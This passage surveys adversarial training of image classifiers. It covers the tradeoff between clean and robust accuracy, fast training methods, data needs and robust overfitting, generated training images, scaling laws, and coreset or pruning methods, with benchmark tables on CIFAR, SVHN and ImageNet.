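Both arguments that robustness need not lower clean accuracy also assume that an allowed change to an image never alters its correct label. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that at 8/255 it sometimes does. If so, some of the conflict between robustness and accuracy is real, and a classifier that always kept the original label would sometimes disagree with people.

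*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites another explanation, Nakkiran's proposal that accuracy falls because the family of classifiers is too simple. Raghunathan and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the loss, since deep networks can fit even random labels. But the proposal fits well with the trouble Mądry and colleagues had training small networks against PGD.

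### How much recent work has recovered

Two papers from 2026 trace part of the loss in clean accuracy to particular training images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* analyses a simple model in which hard examples have only a weak useful feature. Training on more hard examples raises clean accuracy on hard test examples, but it also lowers robust accuracy on them if the attacker's budget is larger than the feature's strength, because the attacker can then reverse the feature the classifier has learned to use. The same conflict between clean and robust accuracy arises in Tsipras's task, but here it affects only the hard examples.

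In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues picked out the training images that the network classified correctly but that an attack could make it misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on just these images hardly affected robustness and, with a suitable setting, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on the most fragile images apparently lower clean accuracy while adding almost no robustness.

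Their training method therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for those images. It also adds a penalty that encourages the network's output to change smoothly between two attacked versions of the same picture. They compared it with earlier methods on a PreActResNet-18, partly using published scores. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
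| PGD training with weight averaging | 83.50% / 49.89% | 57.26% / 25.83% |
| ReBAT (2023) | 82.09% / 50.72% | 56.13% / 27.60% |
| RPAT (2025) | 82.27% / 50.75% | 56.43% / 27.63% |
| Wang and colleagues' method (2026) | 82.76% / 51.65% | 56.92% / 28.08% |

The last two methods each improve on both of ReBAT's numbers by less than one point, so the trade-off is not completely fixed for a given network and dataset. But an ordinary network of nearly the same type reaches 93.02% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points higher, and three years of work have closed little of that gap.

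The same pattern holds for larger networks. Bunzel matched 184 of the robust models on *RobustBench* with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models' average clean accuracy was lower by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. About half the matches were approximate. With exact matches alone, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14 points and the other two barely change.

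Only two robust models had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. One of them was on ImageNet, where Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from older training recipes even when improved ones existed, so the true loss of accuracy on ImageNet is probably a little larger than the averages show.

### What the fast methods pay

The *FastAT Benchmark* recorded clean accuracy for every method, which changes the picture from its AutoAttack ranking. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack:

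| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 85.10% / 49.15% | 65.52% / 22.06% | 57.33% / 11.33% |
| SSAT | 84.80% / 38.33% | 66.79% / 18.83% | 59.82% / 11.94% |
| FGSM-PCO | 84.69% / 48.52% | 64.45% / 19.97% | 59.67% / 11.24% |
| FGSM-UAP | 80.61% / 49.44% | 57.84% / 25.84% | 49.39% / 18.90% |
| LIET | 80.68% / 49.99% | 50.47% / 26.64% | 44.80% / 19.88% |
| Multi-step PGD, weight averaging | 82.36% / 50.49% | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% |

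On CIFAR-10, GAT's trade-off looks favorable, with clean accuracy 4.4 points higher than LIET's and robust accuracy 0.8 points lower. The trade-off is worse on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-100, GAT's clean accuracy is 15 points higher than LIET's, but its robust accuracy is 4.6 points lower. On Tiny-ImageNet, SSAT also leads LIET by 15 points in clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is only 60% of LIET's.

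LIET also has lower clean accuracy than multi-step training on CIFAR-100, by seven points, although the two nearly tie on robust accuracy. FGSM-UAP, which starts its attacks from a single perturbation that works on many images, has 7.4 points more clean accuracy than LIET there and only 0.8 points less robust accuracy. It seems the better choice for most purposes on that dataset, even though LIET ranks higher under AutoAttack.

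Pan and Yao see a fundamental tension between clean and robust accuracy in these results. The methods at the top of the table fit that description well, but some others are worse on both measures. On CIFAR-10, the free method reached 75.20% clean and 44.34% robust accuracy, and plain FGSM reached 69.17% and 37.28%. GAT beats both methods on both measures, so a network with low clean accuracy has not necessarily gained robustness in exchange.

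Unusually high clean accuracy is suspicious. A network trained against a full-strength attack has to give up features that the attacker can reverse, even though they help on clean images. If a fast method has much higher clean accuracy than a sound multi-step run with the same network and budget, its network has probably kept many of these features.

This can happen because the training attack is too weak. Catastrophic overfitting is the extreme case, and Teymourian and colleagues stress that it does not lower clean accuracy. SSAT, which is designed not to train only on full-size perturbations, may lose robustness less severely. Training on smaller perturbations lowers clean accuracy less, as in Tsipras's runs at 2/255 and 4/255.

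GAT probably has a different problem. The weight of its penalty on changed outputs acts like β in TRADES, and the benchmark may set it too low for the datasets with more classes, which would favor clean accuracy over robustness. The results are consistent with this explanation, since GAT's lead in clean accuracy over averaged multi-step training grows from 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 7.9 on CIFAR-100 and 9.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, while its deficit in robust accuracy grows from 1.3 to 4.8 and 8.4 points.

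Which balance is best depends on how often attacks occur. If a share $q$ of all pictures comes from an attacker, the overall accuracy is

$$(1-q) \times \text{clean accuracy} + q \times \text{robust accuracy}.$$

By this measure, GAT beats LIET on CIFAR-100 unless attackers send more than about 77% of the pictures. An ordinary ResNet-18, with 93.02% clean accuracy and essentially no robustness, beats LIET on CIFAR-10 until attacks make up about 20% of the pictures. Yang and colleagues worry that this reasoning will lead designers to give up on robustness, since most street signs a self-driving car encounters are regular ones. An average is the wrong measure where one successful attack can do serious harm. But a group that expects few attacks, and can tolerate an occasional successful one, may be better off with an ordinary network.

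## How much data robustness needs, and what large compute buys

A shortage of training images may explain part of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose, and it explains their low robust accuracy better. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported a CIFAR-10 network that was about 50 percentage points less accurate on attacked test images than on attacked training images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues later found much the same gap.

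### Why an attack raises the number of examples needed

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this can happen even in a very simple task. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each example is a list of $d$ numbers:

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g, \qquad g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

The learner does not know $\theta$, the centre of the positive class. The entries of $\theta$ have a typical size of 1, while the noise σ grows like $d^{1/4}$, so a single entry of an input gives little information about its class.

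Suppose $d = 3{,}072$, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, each entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and σ = 4. A learner with one labelled example can use $w = yx$ as its estimate of $\theta$ and classify new examples by the sign of $\sum_i w_i x_i$. For a new positive example, this sum has a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of about 900, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 1,000 examples wrong.

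An attacker who can change each entry by ε can lower the sum by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The entries of $w$ are mostly noise, with an average size of about 3.3, so an attack with ε = 0.5 lowers the sum by about 5,000, and accuracy falls to about 2%. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in $w$ by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so the same attack lowers the sum by less. Accuracy under attack is about 74% with four examples and above 99% with nine.

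In general the attack stops working once $\epsilon\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ is small compared with the entries of $\theta$. Since σ² grows like $\sqrt{d}$, the number of examples needed for robustness grows like

$$n \propto \epsilon^2 \sqrt{d}.$$

No other learning method can do much better. With only a few training examples, even the best possible estimate of $\theta$ has entries close to zero. If they are all smaller than $\epsilon$, the attacker can subtract the estimate from positive examples and add it to negative ones. The training examples then give no way to tell the two classes apart, so any classifier trained on them is wrong about half the time. Schmidt and colleagues show that this happens whenever $n$ is below a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$.

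For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55. For an ImageNet photograph cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 388, seven times as much. These values show how the need for data grows with image size, but not how many images a real dataset should have, because the theorems leave their constants unspecified. At $d = 3{,}072$ and ε = 0.25, the expression in the lower bound is less than one.

The proof also assumes strong noise and a learner with no prior information about $\theta$. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy and that a network's design already encodes some information about images. In a second task, where every entry is either +1 or −1, rounding each entry to the nearer value undoes any attack that changes each entry by less than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer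 greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers. On all three, networks needed significantly more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. Only SVHN was large enough for both clean and robust accuracy to level off, and clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images. This result is more hopeful than the one Tsipras and colleagues proved for their invented task, in which no amount of data could give both kinds of accuracy.

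### Robust overfitting and early stopping

When data are short, longer training can make a network less robust. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tested the network throughout. Robust accuracy on test images jumped when the schedule cut the learning rate at round 100, peaked shortly afterwards and then declined, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This robust overfitting appeared on every dataset they tried:

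| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The remedy is early stopping, or keeping the network from the best round of training instead of the last. With early stopping, Mądry's method, plain PGD training, reached 57.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step attack, compared with the 56.6% published for TRADES on the same type of network. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its accuracy dropped to about 49%. Much of its apparent lead over Mądry's method in 2019 therefore came from early stopping.

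Choosing the round by its score on the test images would make the result look too good, so Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images for the choice. With a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the best round. Attacking 1,000 images after every round adds about 2% to the compute for a training set of 50,000. Stopping training early saves far more compute than this adds, since the CIFAR-10 schedule continued past round 150 although the network was at its best soon after round 100.

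Several other remedies, including penalties on large weights, blanking out parts of pictures and blending pairs of pictures, did no better than early stopping alone. A larger network was more robust, but it still lost robustness late in training. Combining early stopping with 500,000 extra unlabelled images gave the one clear improvement, raising robust accuracy to 59.8%.

All of these scores come from PGD, and AutoAttack gives lower ones. One of the group's larger networks scores 53.42% under it.

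### Extra images without labels

Adversarial training mainly teaches a network to give the same answer when a picture changes slightly, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) prove for Schmidt's task that the additional examples can all be unlabelled, though a constant factor more of them are needed. In practice, an ordinary network predicts the labels, as in Raghunathan's experiment, and TRADES then trains a new network on all the images.

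"Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness" added 500,000 pictures to CIFAR-10 from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. A classifier picked the 50,000 most suitable pictures for each class, and any that were close to test images were removed. Compared with the published TRADES network, robust accuracy rose from 55.4% to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. The PGD attack used was carefully tuned, but AutoAttack did not exist yet, so both robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

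The guessed labels worked almost as well as true ones. On SVHN at 4/255, adding 531,000 images with guessed labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and using their true labels gave 86.4%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10, where adding unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues also trained networks on only 8,000 of the original 50,000 labelled images plus the 500,000 unlabelled ones, and these did better than networks trained on all 50,000 labelled images alone.

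Adding 100,000 unlabelled images gave roughly half the gain of adding 500,000. But extra images can't replace the attack steps, since a network trained normally on the same enlarged set had 0% robust accuracy.

### Altered and generated images

Many groups don't have a large set of suitable images, so researchers next tried to get more out of the original training set. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) used CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Combined with weight averaging, CutMix raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the previous best of 57.14% to 60.07%.

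CutMix did not improve the best single epoch, which is why earlier researchers had judged such augmentations useless. But it did stop robust overfitting, the decline in robustness late in training. Weight averaging works best when the networks are about equally good, and robust overfitting adds progressively worse networks to the average.

Altered images stay close to their originals, which limits what they can add. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore also used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into images step by step. The model had learned only from CIFAR-10's training images, but the images it generated raised robust accuracy to 63.58%. Combining a million of these images with CutMix gave 64.20%.

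Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the generator with a newer one and varied the number of pictures. These are their results for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 after 400 rounds:

| Generated images | Best clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best round | AutoAttack, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.55% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 86.15% | 55.71% | 48.85% |
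| 100,000 | 88.20% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 89.71% | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 90.76% | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 91.13% | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 91.15% | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 91.24% | 64.53% | 64.51% |

All of these runs took the same training time because each epoch used 50,000 images, 15,000 original and 35,000 generated, whatever the size of the generated set. With 500,000 generated images, robust accuracy rose by 8.4 points, more than four fifths of the gain from 50 million, and robust overfitting disappeared. Clean accuracy rises too, so adding generated images may be the best use of a small group's resources in adversarial training.

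The levelling-off after 500,000 images is partly due to the short schedule. At 35,000 generated images per round, the network trains on at most 14 million in 400 rounds, so most of the 50 million went unused. Wang and colleagues also think the network was too small to benefit from so many. Extra compute helps only when there are enough images. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 rounds raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, doubling the schedule from 400 to 800 rounds lowered even the best round's robust accuracy, from 54.57% to 53.13%.

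Their largest run trained a WideResNet-70 on 50 million images for 2,000 rounds, using eight A100 data-centre GPUs. The model reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The quality of the generated images also matters. FID, the usual measure, is the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. Cutting the generator from 20 steps to five raised FID from 1.8 to 35.5 and lowered robust accuracy from 63.35% to 57.78%, which was still better than using no generated images. Adding CutMix no longer helped and slightly lowered robust accuracy.

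Classifier training times don't include the time needed to train the generator. According to *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), training a common type of diffusion model on CIFAR-10 can take 30 hours on an A100, while adversarial training of a ResNet-18 takes about four hours on an RTX 4090, a gaming card. A group working on CIFAR-10 can avoid training a generator by downloading Wang's million images, but a group with its own dataset has to train one or find a suitable one.

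The generator's training data can also limit how much generated images help. On Tiny-ImageNet, images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.56% to 23.40%. Images from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%, so most of that improvement came from data outside Tiny-ImageNet.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images. Combining this with training on generated images consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

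### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues measured what happens when the network, the number of images and the compute all grow together. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. The loss under attack closely followed the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images, nearly all of them used only once. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. Poorer images raise both $B$ and $E$, so a larger set of bad pictures cannot fully replace a smaller set of good ones.

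Training takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of $6ND$ for language models. The factor is larger here because training includes attack steps and an image network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

For a fixed amount of compute, a larger network leaves room for fewer images. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

$$N \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)},$$

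where $C$ is the compute. With good images both exponents are close to one half, so a group with four times the compute should roughly double both the network and the number of images.

By this rule, Wang's best network was too large for the compute used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and showed it more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher than Wang's, and takes less than a third of the compute to run.

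Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy, the record in 2024, and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its training processed 500 million images, including repeats, and took more than $10^{21}$ operations. That is at least five times Wang's compute, and the network scored two points higher than the 79-million-weight one. A single H100, a data-centre GPU, would need about a month at full speed, and real training would take longer. All the experiments together took more than ten times as much compute as this one network.

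### A ceiling near 90%

If the network and the dataset grew without limit and the generated images were perfect, only $E$ would remain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would then be about 90%. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100s.

To find out why accuracy should stop short of 100%, they had three people and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. Counting the other 7,371 images as correct, the three people averaged 90.46% accuracy. They classed 727 of the images as invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original class. Some of these images show nothing clear. In others, the attack has produced a recognisable object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

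Excluding the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. By this measure, the attacks spoil about 7% of the test set, slightly less than the 10% suggested by the average human score. The two figures differ partly because some of these pictures are hard even without an attack. The people scored about 25 points higher on the clean versions but still got about one in nine wrong.

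The human score and the predicted ceiling agree closely, but both numbers are uncertain. The human score comes from only three people, all members of the research team. The ceiling is extrapolated far beyond any network they trained, and it depends on converting a loss into an accuracy. The spoiled images are better evidence that 100% accuracy is impossible at 8/255, because anyone can look at them.

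### The records and what they measure

Progress since then has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's 2026 count has 75.28% robust accuracy, 1.6 points more than Bartoldson's. On CIFAR-100, Wang's 2023 network still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, with 42.66% robust accuracy.

The CIFAR-100 runner-up, MeanSparse, adds an extra operation to Wang's already trained network. The modified network scores 44.78% under AutoAttack, two points higher than the original. Athalye's attack method, which replaces such an operation on the backward pass, lowers the score to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's.

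In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues raise a different doubt about the leading scores. Generated training images may closely resemble the benchmark's test images in the features that networks use, which could inflate the scores of models trained on them.

Whether this resemblance is unfair depends on what the generator was trained on. The CIFAR-10 generators learned only from the training images, so any resemblance to the test images comes from the training and test sets being alike. Rebuffi and colleagues considered it ideal for added images to be as close to the test images as to the training images. But Bartoldson's best network was trained on 300 million generated images, 30,000 for every test image, and covering one narrow dataset so densely may help much less on photographs from elsewhere.

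The concern is more serious for Tiny-ImageNet because its images are a subset of ImageNet's. A generator trained on ImageNet may have learned from the full-size originals of the test images, so part of the rise to 31.30% could come from that overlap.

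## Adversarial training on part of the data

Few small groups can train on hundreds of millions of generated images. Some researchers have instead asked how much of an ordinary training set adversarial training needs. They save compute either by dropping some of the images or by training on every image but attacking only some of them.

With a K-step attack, an attacked image takes K+1 passes through the network and a clean image takes one. If $f$ is the share of images that training keeps or attacks, the average number of passes per image in the full training set is

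$$f(K+1) \;\text{ if training drops the rest}, \qquad f(K+1) + (1-f) \;\text{ if it uses the rest unattacked}.$$

With ten-step attacks, attacking half the images therefore takes (11 + 1)/2 = 6 passes per image in place of 11:

| Training | Passes per image |
|---|---|
| All images, ten-step attack | 11 |
| All images, ten-step attack on half of them | 6 |
| Half the images, ten-step attack | 5.5 |
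| All images, ten-step attack on 30% of them | 4 |
| 30% of the images, ten-step attack | 3.3 |
| All images, single-step attack | 2 |

To match the two passes of single-step training, a ten-step method would have to attack only 10% of the images or train on only 18% of them. Both approaches leave the attack unchanged, so they avoid the collapses of single-step training and work for attacks that have no good single-step version.

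### Matching the full gradient

A coreset is a small subset of the training data chosen to stand in for the whole. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, brought coresets to adversarial training, and they added theory and larger experiments in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022). Their method looks for a subset $S$, with a weight $\gamma_j$ for each image in it, that gives nearly the same gradient as the full dataset:

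$$\min_{S,\,\gamma} \; \Big\| \sum_{i} g_i - \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j\, g_j \Big\|.$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the adversarial loss on image $i$ with respect to the network's weights. If the two sums were equal, a step of gradient descent on the subset would change the network exactly as a step on the full dataset would.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a bound that shows how much a mismatch matters. For a convex loss $L$ and $T$ training steps,

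$$\min_t L(\theta_t) - L(\theta^*) \le \frac{\Delta\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{\Delta}{T}\sum_t \Gamma_t,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the best possible set of weights, $\Delta$ limits how far the weights can be from it, $\sigma$ limits the size of the gradients and $\Gamma_t$ is the mismatch at step $t$. Longer training shrinks the first term. The second depends on the average mismatch, so more steps don't help unless the match improves. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so the bound is a reason to try the method and not a guarantee that it works.

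Coreset methods already existed for ordinary training, but the adversarial loss on an image is a maximum over all allowed attacks, and it isn't obvious how to differentiate a maximum. Danskin's theorem, which also justifies adversarial training itself, allows the gradient to be computed with the best attack held fixed. In the toy loss $L(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, the weight $\theta$ and the attack $\delta$ are single numbers. At $\theta = 0.4$, the best attack is $\delta = 0.4$ and the loss is 0.08. If the weight rises to 0.41 and the attack stays the same, the loss rises to 0.084. Recomputing the attack would raise it only slightly more, to 0.08405, because the loss is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum. As the change in the weight shrinks, this difference becomes negligible even relative to the rise in loss.

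The program can therefore attack each image with PGD, hold the attacked image fixed, and compute an ordinary gradient on it. The gradient is approximate because PGD only approximates the worst-case attack.

Finding the best subset exactly would take far too long, so the program builds it greedily. One of the two algorithms that Dolatabadi and colleagues use, GradMatch, works like this:

1. Start with an empty subset. The remaining error is the full gradient.
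2. Add the image whose gradient has the largest dot product, ignoring its sign, with the remaining error.
3. Recompute the weights of all chosen images to make the error as small as possible.
4. Repeat until the subset is large enough.

Suppose four images have the gradients (4, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1), which add up to (7, 4). GradMatch picks (4, 0) first and gives it a weight of 1.75, which leaves an error of (0, 4). It then picks (1, 2) and changes the weights to 1.25 and 2, which reduces the error to zero. Real gradients have far more than two entries, so some error remains. The other algorithm, Craig, picks images so that every image in the dataset has a close match in the subset, and weights each pick by the number of images it represents.

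To save time, the program compares gradients for the last layer only and selects whole batches instead of single images. Training starts with some rounds on the full dataset. The subset goes out of date as the network changes, so in the main CIFAR-10 runs the program chose a new one every 20 rounds. Choosing a subset requires attacking every image, which takes up to about as much compute as one round on the full dataset. If the subset contains half the images, this adds at most a tenth to the compute for those 20 rounds.

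### Fewer images or fewer rounds

Dolatabadi and colleagues report that coresets make adversarial training two to three times faster with a slight loss of accuracy. These are some of their results with GradMatch, which kept 30% of the images on SVHN and half on the other datasets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and training time:

| Training | Full dataset | Coreset |
|---|---|---|
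| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.41% / 44.19%, 344 min | 83.07% / 41.52%, 179 min |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.14% / 41.39%, 293 min | 80.67% / 45.23%, 148 min |
| SVHN, PGD | 95.32% / 53.02%, 389 min | 95.57% / 50.41%, 126 min |
| 100 ImageNet classes, PGD | 67.10% / 40.52%, 855 min | 65.18% / 40.72%, 404 min |

The CIFAR-10 tests used 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts, which is careful but weaker than AutoAttack. Coresets also halved the training time for perceptual adversarial training, which limits the attacker using a learned measure of how different two pictures look. This training normally took 28 hours on CIFAR-10, and using coresets lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

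With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the coreset raised robust accuracy by nearly four points. That looks like a bonus, but robust overfitting in the full run is a likelier explanation. Dolatabadi and colleagues also trained a WideResNet-28 for half the usual number of rounds, which makes it possible to compare fewer images with fewer rounds:

| CIFAR-10, PGD training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
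|---|---|---|---|
| All images, all rounds | 86.25% | 45.49% | 2,713 |
| All images, half the rounds | 86.79% | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| Coreset, all rounds | 83.47% | 42.16% | 1,364 |
| Coreset, half the rounds | 84.28% | 48.98% | 523 |

Stopping training halfway gave better results on both accuracies than the full-length coreset run and took less time. The measured 1,024 minutes may be too low, since half of 2,713 minutes is 1,357, but even at 1,357 minutes the shorter run would be no slower than the coreset run.

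The half-length coreset run looks better, since it matched the robust accuracy of the half-length run on all images in half the time, though its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. It should be compared with a run on all images for a quarter of the rounds, which would take the same time, but Dolatabadi and colleagues don't report one. They also don't report an equal-time run on all images when they combine coresets with single-step training. There the coreset cut a 60-round run from 31 minutes to 16 and kept robust accuracy near 48%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.20% to 82.53%. Wong and colleagues had already reached 45% robust accuracy with 15 rounds of single-step training on all the images.

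### Chosen images or random ones

A random subset costs nothing to choose, so it is the natural baseline for any selection method. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, made this comparison with single-step training on CIFAR-10. They dropped images once, early in training, either at random or by loss. The loss-based version removed equal numbers of images with the lowest and highest losses. These are averages over 30 runs:

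| Images dropped | Choice | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 79.68% | 44.59% | 30.2 |
| 20% | Random | 73.26% | 39.63% | 25.6 |
| 20% | By loss | 70.71% | 37.84% | 26.4 |
| 60% | Random | 64.04% | 33.54% | 16.0 |
| 60% | By loss | 50.64% | 25.32% | 16.6 |

Random choice worked best at both sizes, but it was still a poor tradeoff, because halving the training time lowered robust accuracy by 11 points and clean accuracy by 16. Kaufmann and colleagues traced the damage to dropping low-loss images, which the network already classified with confidence. They had expected many of these to be redundant. Dropping only high-loss images preserved robustness nearly as well as random choice.

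Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, cite that result as a reason to doubt loss-based pruning, and propose two better-founded criteria. One is GradMatch on attacked images. The other, Adv-GLISTER, picks the subset that gives the best predictions on attacked validation images. Both choose a new subset every 20 rounds. With TRADES and 30% of CIFAR-10, the results after 100 rounds were:

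| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 82.73% | 49.06% | 416 |
| Bullet-Train, all images | 84.60% | 47.93% | 193 |
| Adv-GLISTER, 30% | 77.62% | 41.61% | 121 |
| GradMatch, 30% | 75.67% | 42.19% | 138 |

In Li and colleagues' results, pruning lowered robust accuracy by about seven points and clean accuracy by five to seven, although they write in their abstract that both are similar or better. Training for more rounds didn't make up for the loss. GradMatch reached 43.63% after 200 rounds, which by their timings took nearly three quarters as long as 100 rounds on all the images.

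Bullet-Train, an earlier method that keeps every image but uses less compute to attack some of them, lost only about one point of robust accuracy and was more than twice as fast as full training. On CIFAR-100, it was faster and more accurate than either pruning method, each of which kept half the images. Li and colleagues did not compare their subsets with random ones, although their main objection to Kaufmann's method concerned that comparison.

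Dolatabadi and colleagues compared coresets with random subsets for TRADES on CIFAR-10, and report that training on coresets gave more robust models at every subset size they tried. But drawing a new random subset every round may be a harder baseline than the random subsets they used. It is much the same as training on the whole dataset for fewer rounds, which beat their own full-length coreset training.

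### EasyCore

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, propose keeping the easy images. Their method, EasyCore, trains an ordinary network once and scores each image by the average size of its pixel gradient over the $N$ rounds of training:

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big\| \nabla_x L(\theta_t, x, y) \big\|_2.$$

It then keeps the images with the lowest scores. These tend to be typical members of their class, while odd or mislabelled images near the boundary between classes score high. Ramesh and colleagues argue that fitting the odd images bends the decision boundary and brings it closer to the typical ones. They claim this selection improves robustness under both ordinary and adversarial training, but the evidence for the two claims is very different.

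For ordinary training, they tested with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/2550, a tenth of the usual one. On 60% of CIFAR-100, EasyCore reached 31.88% robust accuracy, compared with 24.45% for a random subset. On 60% of CIFAR-10, it reached 56.11%, compared with 49.51%, but lost nearly four points of clean accuracy. On 20% of CIFAR-10, the random subset had higher robust and clean accuracy.

The abstract reports the gain of up to seven points without stating the perturbation budget of 0.8/255, which is needed to interpret the gain. This budget is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, so an attacker who had to save the altered image could not change it at all. These results give no evidence that dropping hard images would make an ordinarily trained network robust at 8/255.

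The claim about adversarial training is much stronger. Ramesh and colleagues trained with TRADES and tested with 20-step PGD at the full 8/255. They also ran Craig coresets, renewed every 20 rounds but without the initial rounds on all the images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy:

| Dataset | Share kept | Random | Craig coreset | EasyCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 66.94% / 36.27% | 68.12% / 40.26% | 68.05% / 38.71% |
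| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 78.07% / 46.27% | 74.82% / 45.98% | 79.45% / 48.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 34.72% / 14.05% | 36.48% / 12.66% | 39.12% / 19.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 47.54% / 22.40% | 46.45% / 17.51% | 50.25% / 25.53% |

EasyCore beat random choice on both clean accuracy and robustness in all four rows. The Craig coresets were more robust than random subsets only on the smaller share of CIFAR-10, but the inventors of a rival method ran them and left out a step that Dolatabadi and colleagues consider important. EasyCore's advantage may not extend to larger images, since the random subset was about one point more robust on 40% of a 100-class ImageNet subset at 4/255.

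Ramesh and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack or train on the full dataset for comparison. In Li's runs, a TRADES network scored about three points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, so EasyCore's scores are probably a little too high. Its lead over random choice may well hold under AutoAttack. Keeping 60% of the images seems to lower both clean and robust accuracy by two or three points compared with the TRADES paper's ResNet-18, which was trained on all of CIFAR-10 and tested with a similar attack.

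The reported training times also leave out the scoring run. If that run has as many rounds as the adversarial one, it adds about two passes per image per round, while training on 60% of the images saves 4.4 passes. A group that trains many networks on the same dataset needs to score the images only once, and Ramesh and colleagues found similar scores with two different networks.

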